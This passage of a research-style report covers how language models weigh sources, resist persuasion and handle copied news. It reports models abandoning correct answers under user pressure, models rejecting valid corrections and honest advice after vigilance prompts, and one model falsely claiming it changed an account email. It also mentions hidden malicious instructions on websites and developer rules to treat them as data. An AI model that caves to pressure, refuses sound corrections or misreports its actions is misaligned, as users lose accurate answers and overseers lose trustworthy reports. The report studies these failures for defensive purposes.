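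Being good at persuasion doesn't seem to make a model much better at resisting it either. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had one model try to extract money from another in a negotiation, and found a correlation of only 0.33 between skill at persuading and skill at resisting.

The models in Robinson and colleagues' experiment could often recognise bad advice. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the situations that malicious suggestions would lead to an average rating of −0.47, compared with 0.54 for honest suggestions. They failed mainly because they didn't use this judgement when choosing what to do.

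### Telling a correction from manipulation

A user who disputes a chatbot's answer may be correcting a real mistake or trying to get a false statement out of it. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models respond differently in the two cases. They used exam-style questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and kept only those that a model answered the same way four times. A simulated user then demanded the correct answer if the model had been wrong, or a false one if it had been right.

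The user applied one of four kinds of pressure:

- Plain disagreement, such as "That's wrong".
- Authority, from "I work in this field" to a claim to be one of the recognised authorities on the subject.
- Citation of a textbook, without quoting it. The book was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.
- Persistence, in which the user repeated the same answer up to five times.

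The user never gave an argument, so the model could only check the question again and decide how much to trust the user. The table shows how often four of the models gave in, first when the user was wrong and then when the user was right.

| Model | Disagreement | Authority | Citation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 7% / 61% | 14% / 67% | 25% / 83% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 75% / 90% | 78% / 86% | 69% / 92% |
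| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 82% / 92% | 97% / 93% | 93% / 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | 97% / 99% | 96% / 98% | 100% / 99% |

Llama accepted nearly every valid correction, but only because it gave in to almost everyone. To separate discrimination from general readiness to give in, Basta and colleagues use two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

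H is how often the model gives in when the user is right, and F is how often it gives in when the user is wrong. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A model that gives in to 84 percent of right users and 50 percent of wrong ones has a d′ of 1, and so does a model that gives in to 50 percent of right users and 16 percent of wrong ones. The two models tell right users from wrong ones equally well, but the second is more reluctant to change its answer, so its c is 0.5 while the first model's is −0.5.

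Only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro discriminated well, with d′ between about 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure. DeepSeek's d′ was 0.48 under authority pressure and −0.45 under citation pressure. The model gave in slightly more often to invented textbooks than to real ones, though that difference could be chance. Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at discriminating.

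Stronger wording made little difference, and if anything, stronger statements swayed the GPT-6 models less. Sustained argument can have more effect, at least on older models. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of knowledge questions was only 27 percent under repeated misleading persuasion.

Basta and colleagues assume that a vigilant model would give in to a citation or a claim of expertise no more readily than to plain disagreement, because it can't check the citation or the expertise. That seems too strict. Users who name a standard textbook are probably right more often than users who just say "wrong", so a citation should count for something. The stronger evidence of a fault is that citations made some models worse at telling right users from wrong ones.

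Even GPT-6 Luna's results look less impressive given its usual accuracy. Of the questions it answered consistently, it got 1,306 right and 148 wrong. If users who claimed authority disputed all of these answers, the model would correct about 90 errors and abandon about 87 correct answers. Real users probably dispute wrong answers more often than correct ones, so corrections would outnumber abandoned correct answers by a wider margin.

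Models were much firmer when a clear rule covered the action. In a second experiment, they acted as customer support agents who could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, each had 960 conversations without valid verification and never broke the rule. They also carried out at least 98 percent of verified requests. The smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, made the change in 36 percent of the unverified conversations in which the user claimed authority. Ministral 3 8B refused half the verified requests, and in a fifth of them it said it had changed the address when it hadn't.

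The rule specified exactly which evidence these models should look for, and the system message contained it. A user who disputes a point of law provides no comparable evidence.

### Too much suspicion

A model that rejected every claim from an interested party would lose a lot of true information. Companies advertise good products as well as bad ones, patients campaign for treatments that work, and an innocent defendant has as much reason to deny a crime as a guilty one. Interested parties also often know the most about their subject. In the credit card example, a recommendation from the adviser with a 4-unit bonus still raised the probability that card A was better from 50 to 66 percent.

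Instructions that make models harder to manipulate often make them harder to correct. Basta and colleagues told three models to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to check an answer, and to change it only if the check or a sound argument supported the change. Under authority pressure, the rate at which Llama gave in to wrong users fell from 97 to 11 percent, but the rate at which it accepted valid corrections also fell, from 99 to 38 percent. GPT-6 Luna's rates fell from 7 to 1 percent and from 61 to 32 percent, respectively. Its ability to tell valid corrections from wrong ones (d′) didn't reliably improve under any kind of pressure, so the instruction had mostly made it less likely to change its answers.

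Robinson and colleagues found a similar drawback with two remedies that didn't involve training. One was a sentence warning that the advice might be helpful or manipulative. The other, called a vigilance harness, is a program that queries the model in separate conversations. In one, the model identifies the action the adviser recommends. In another, it rates where that action would lead, without access to the adviser's argument. In a third, it chooses an action without advice. The program keeps a trust score for the adviser, starting at 0.5, and adjusts it after each rating. If the adviser and the model disagree, the program follows the adviser only when the trust score is higher than the model's usual success rate.

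| | Malicious adviser | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

Without any adviser, the models solved 71.2 percent of the problems. The harness therefore protected them from malicious advice largely by giving all advice very little influence, which also removed most of the benefit of an honest adviser. This is partly because the trust score rises gradually. Suppose a model usually succeeds 70 percent of the time and rates each of an honest adviser's suggestions at 0.6. The trust score rises to 0.59, then 0.67, then 0.73, so the program overrules the adviser twice before it starts following the advice.

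Going by the averages in the table, the harness solves more problems than no remedy only if at least about a third of advisers are malicious. That proportion may be realistic for links to free game downloads, but probably not for advice from colleagues. The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad, though installing a virus is usually worse than missing a bargain.

Asking for evidence may be a better response than believing or refusing. In the negotiations that Sakhawat and colleagues studied, models defended their money better by seeking verification than by refusing. In Basta and colleagues' experiment, models asked a clarifying question in 17 percent of conversations about their answers, but the simulated user never replied, so the experiment couldn't show whether asking helps a model accept more of the valid corrections.

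## How can models be taught to weigh sources better, and by whose ranking?

Developers can improve how a model weighs sources by training it differently, changing which documents it receives, or removing copies before it reads them. Small experiments support all three approaches. Most of these methods need a ranking of sources, and people disagree about who should supply it.

| Method | What it changes | Where the ranking comes from |
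|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning against repetition | The model's weights | The same model's earlier preferences |
| Fine-tuning on credibility labels | The model's weights | Whoever labels the documents |
| Fixed weights for each type of source | The order of search results | The developer |
| Weights estimated from agreement | How much each source's answer counts | The majority of sources |
| Removing copies | The documents the model reads | No ranking needed |

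Simpler methods have worked less well. Prompts that tell a model to consider its sources help only a little. Warning models about manipulative advisers also makes them reject honest ones, and researchers haven't yet shown that including web addresses in training data makes a model trust better sites more.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues found that a repeated table could outweigh one from a government agency. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B to keep its preferences among sources but stop changing its answer when a table appeared twice.

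They used two copies of the model. The teacher is frozen, so its weights never change. The student has the same weights plus a small set of adjustable ones. Each training example consists of two prompts about the same conflict, one showing each table once and the other repeating one of the tables. The teacher reads only the prompt without repetition. The student reads both, and training moves both of its answers towards the teacher's:

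loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × KL(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. If the teacher gives a newspaper's answer a probability of 70 percent and the student gives it only 40 percent after seeing the rival table twice, the divergence is 0.18. If the student gives it 65 percent instead, the divergence is 0.006. The term weighted 0.2 keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts from drifting.

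Schuster and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and named people, then tested it with government agencies and social media users, neither of which appeared in the training data. The test prompts also included an instruction to consider credibility, so the results show the combined effect of the training and the instruction. The figures in the table are percentage points.

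| Government agency compared with | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the agency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79 percent in one comparison and 78 percent in the other. The model kept 72.5 percent of its preference for an agency over no source, and its very weak preference for an agency over a social media user grew.

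This is a good result for one small model, but the teacher's preferences were the standard, so the method would teach a bad ranking just as well as a good one. The training also included copied testimony but no independent confirmations, so the model may have learned to undervalue agreement between two witnesses who reached the same conclusion separately.

### Training a model to use credibility labels

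A model can also learn to follow someone else's judgement of a source. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility. Models of the time, including ChatGPT, made little use of such labels, so the researchers built about 15,000 training examples. For each one, they gave GPT-3.5 a question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They then fine-tuned other models to produce such explanations.

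One test used 480 news questions, with fake articles making up between half and three-quarters of the documents. Mistral 7B scored 0.20 with unlabelled documents and 0.32 with labels, while the fine-tuned version scored 0.61.

The labels in this test were always right about the source, because Pan and colleagues had generated the fake articles themselves and marked them as low. The labels in the training data measured only how well a document matched the question, so the model had learned to act on labels regardless of what they were based on. This is useful because models often recognise a bad source and use it anyway, but someone still has to assign the labels.

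### Weighting sources by agreement

The simplest way to assign weights to sources is by hand. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance score by a weight for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose these weights themselves and don't claim they are the best.

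In a test with 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48 to 72 percent. The share of planted false documents fell only from 32 to 28 percent, even though they all carried a low-weight label. If a dishonest publisher got a false article labelled as peer-reviewed, the article would receive the highest weight.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the weights instead, by checking sources against each other. Their program collects each source's answers to a set of questions and starts by giving all sources equal weight. It then repeats two steps until the weights settle:

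1. For each question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
2. Score each source by how often it gave the chosen answer, leaving out questions it didn't answer.

With N sources, a source with score w gets a weight of N × w − 1. In one example, six sources were asked when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no date. A majority vote picks 2018. But the two sources that gave 2018 had scores of 0.26 and 0.32, and so weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The source that gave 2017 had a score of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote picks 2017, which is correct.

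Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real claims, using Google News to check them. It estimated that 17.5 percent of one politician's statements were true, compared with 16.5 percent according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an X account that posted breaking news, the estimate was 66 percent, lower than the 74 percent the researchers found in their own check, probably because fewer outlets had covered such recent claims.

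### How copies defeat the weighting

Agreement is a good guide to reliability only if the sources don't copy each other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example in which five databases list the employers of five computer scientists. Database A is right about all five. Databases D and E copied C, and E added an error of its own.

Hwang and colleagues' procedure works well on A, B and C alone. For four of the five scientists, at least two of these sources agree, and A is always in the majority. The procedure therefore gives A the most weight and accepts its answer for the fifth scientist, on whom all three disagree. Adding the two copies reverses the ranking.

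| Database | Actually correct | Score using A, B and C | Score using all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| D, copied from C | 40% | – | 100% |
| E, copied from C with one new error | 20% | – | 80% |

Repeating the steps makes this worse. In the first round, C and its copies outvote A and B three to two on where David DeWitt works. In the next round, C and its copies have a combined weight of 11, against 1 for A and B.

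Dong and colleagues detect copying the way historians sort manuscripts, by looking for shared mistakes. Suppose C and D worked independently, each was right 40 percent of the time, and every question had five possible wrong answers. The chance that they would give the same wrong answer to a question is 0.6 × 0.6 / 5, or about 7 percent. The chance that they would do so on all three questions where they share an error is about 1 in 2,700. A and B also agree on three questions, but their shared answers are all true, which would happen by chance about 20 percent of the time.

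This calculation requires some idea of which answers are wrong, and when the copies are in the majority, their mistakes look correct. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, avoids this circularity by grouping sources that have a common origin or agree unusually often, regardless of whether their answers are correct. Each source in a group of k gets a weight of 1/k, so the group has about one vote.

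Berti-Equille tested the method on 13 AI agents built from five base models, rather than on web pages. On 10,000 exam questions, it was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for a majority vote. The method helped because the largest group, six agents based on Llama 3.2, was the least accurate. In pools where the largest group was the most accurate, discounting it made the answers worse. Berti-Equille found no way to tell the two situations apart without knowing some of the answers.

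On three of the four benchmarks, using just 20 questions with known answers to choose the single best agent was more accurate than every method of combining the agents. If this also holds for websites, a developer would do better to check a small sample of each site's claims than to analyse how often sites agree.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

News articles are often copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 19 percent closely matched one from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matching pairs, the most common reasons were that both outlets had run the same news agency story (52 pairs) or had the same owner (40).

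They then tested how such copies affect models, using false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that the reports were all reprints of one story made no significant difference to Llama or to Microsoft's phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note, but by rejecting every claim, including the true ones. It had accepted 64 percent of the false claims after a single report, so it was treating the note as a warning instead of counting the reprints as one source.

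Metales and colleagues' remedy is to show the model only the earliest report from each group of copies. Ordinary software for comparing texts found 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that a language model had reworded. To catch those, the researchers compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in two reports:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

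A reworded copy with ten such items, two of them new, has a novelty of 0.2. The program treats anything below 0.4 as a copy. This threshold caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

They tested the whole system on about 15,000 real articles into which they inserted claims. Without the system, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 percent of the false claims, depending on how the copies were made. With it, phi4 accepted 9 percent when the copies were exact, 14 percent when they were reworded, and 34 percent when the rewriter also added invented details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the reductions were similar, but acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

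The novelty test caught only 17 percent of the real articles that journalists had reworked from a shared source, because journalists usually add their own names and figures. It also can't detect when outlets agree to publish the same lie in separately written articles. But removing copies has an advantage over the other methods, because people who disagree about which newspapers to trust can still agree that a reprint isn't independent evidence.

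### Revising an answer

A program can also check an answer after the model has written it. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) split an answer into separate claims and label whether each retrieved document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. They then tell the model where the documents conflict and ask it to answer again. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60 to 85.03 percent.

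The method treats all documents as equally trustworthy. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues had the model rate the documents' trustworthiness before answering again, and accuracy rose only to 85.19 percent, about one more correct answer in 600. Ratings might help more where the documents differ more in quality. One error the method introduced shows why ratings could matter. A model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages described chewing as illegal too.

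### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, a published description of how it wants Claude to behave. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to judge the quality of what it reads. For example, Claude should trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The passage doesn't list such websites. This fits the document's general preference for good judgement over strict rules, but it means Claude has to rely on whatever ranking it learned in training.

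Askell and colleagues also want Claude to treat instructions in a document or search result as information, not commands. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly gives malicious instructions hidden in a website as an example of how a third party might mislead a model. An earlier version, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, classes file attachments and tool outputs as "untrusted data" by default.

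These rules cover whose instructions a model should follow, but not whose claims it should treat as true. A model could ignore every hidden command in a satirical article and still report the article's claims as news.

### The case for trusting institutions

A system can't avoid ranking its sources, because even counting every page equally gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most pages. That would benefit the Pravda network.

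Schuster and colleagues, whose models mostly preferred institutions to individuals, hold that trust in institutions is generally good, and there are sound reasons for it. A newspaper can lose readers or a lawsuit over a serious error, and a scientific journal can retract a paper, whereas an anonymous account risks very little by being wrong.

But institutions also make mistakes, and Schuster and colleagues note that lobbyists can capture them. Institutions may also have their own conduct to defend. After the fatal crush at Sheffield's Hillsborough football stadium in 1989, police officers blamed drunken fans, and a local news agency passed the allegations to national newspapers. Survivors denied them. In 2012 an independent panel found that the police had altered many officers' statements, and in 2016 an inquest jury found that the fans' behaviour had not contributed to the disaster. A model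 that ranked government above newspapers and newspapers above individuals would have been wrong about the fans for more than twenty years. It might also have counted each newspaper as further confirmation of the police account.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes one form of this problem, testimonial injustice, in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves despite strong evidence of his innocence. The jury wrongs Robinson and also fails to learn the truth. In a related argument about language models, Schuster and colleagues say that institutions tend to reproduce inequalities of race and gender, so a marginalised person's account of these subjects can be more credible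 than the official one.

A model can meet this objection without believing everyone equally. Fricker doesn't count an honest mistake about someone's credibility as testimonial injustice, and a model has good reason to doubt an anonymous claim about a stranger's date of birth. But it's a mistake to doubt people as much when they describe what they saw themselves. A Hillsborough survivor was better placed than a police spokesman to know what had happened on the terraces.

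*Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a source can be much more reliable in one field than another. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* gives the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible about medicines than about films, and adds that ratings for each combination of source and claim don't exist on a large scale.

Ratings can also carry political and national bias. Media Bias/Fact Check focuses on the English-speaking world, and some models were too quick to reject reliable right-leaning outlets. Schuster and colleagues tested only English text, with newspaper names modelled on American ones, and expect that other languages might produce a different ranking. A developer who trained a popular model on one country's ratings would apply them wherever people used the model.

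### Making a ranking easier to challenge

English Wikipedia has a public list of sources that its editors have repeatedly argued about. The grades include "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", and the list links to the discussions behind them. Some grades vary by subject: editors consider *Rolling Stone* generally reliable on culture but its political coverage since 2011 generally unreliable. Anyone who disagrees with a grade can read the arguments and reopen the discussion. That is an advantage over a ranking hidden in a model's weights, although the editors are unelected volunteers and the list omits most of the world's publications.

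Published criteria, like NewsGuard's, help because a publisher can see which ones it failed. But criteria that look neutral can still be unfair, as when a rule that rewards openness about ownership would penalise a dissident who has to publish anonymously.

Another option is to judge each page by the question being asked, instead of giving its publisher a permanent grade. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes deciding, for each question and page, whether to use the page, add context, exclude it or send it for review. A model could then use the bottler's website without comment for the price of the spring water, but add a note about the company's interest when using it for the water's effect on blood pressure. The study didn't test whether this improves a model's answers.

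Users could also rank the sources. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates each source's score from user feedback. This takes the decision away from the developer, but users often can't tell whether an answer is right, and an organised group could raise the score of a source it liked.

Whoever does the ranking, the model can show users where the sources disagree. Models don't yet do this well, even when asked. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini write short reports from documents that contradicted each other. With a plain prompt, 51 percent of the reports' claims agreed with some documents and contradicted others. Detailed instructions to attribute claims and point out conflicts reduced this only to 50 percent. The measure may understate the improvement, because it can split a sentence such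 as "A reports X, but B reports Y" into two one-sided claims.

An answer can show the disagreement without giving each side equal space. If one medical journal contradicted a hundred reprints of the bottler's press release, a good answer would say that the company claims a benefit, the websites repeat its claim, and the only independent study found no benefit. A user who distrusts the journal could still reach a different conclusion, but would know what that conclusion was based on.
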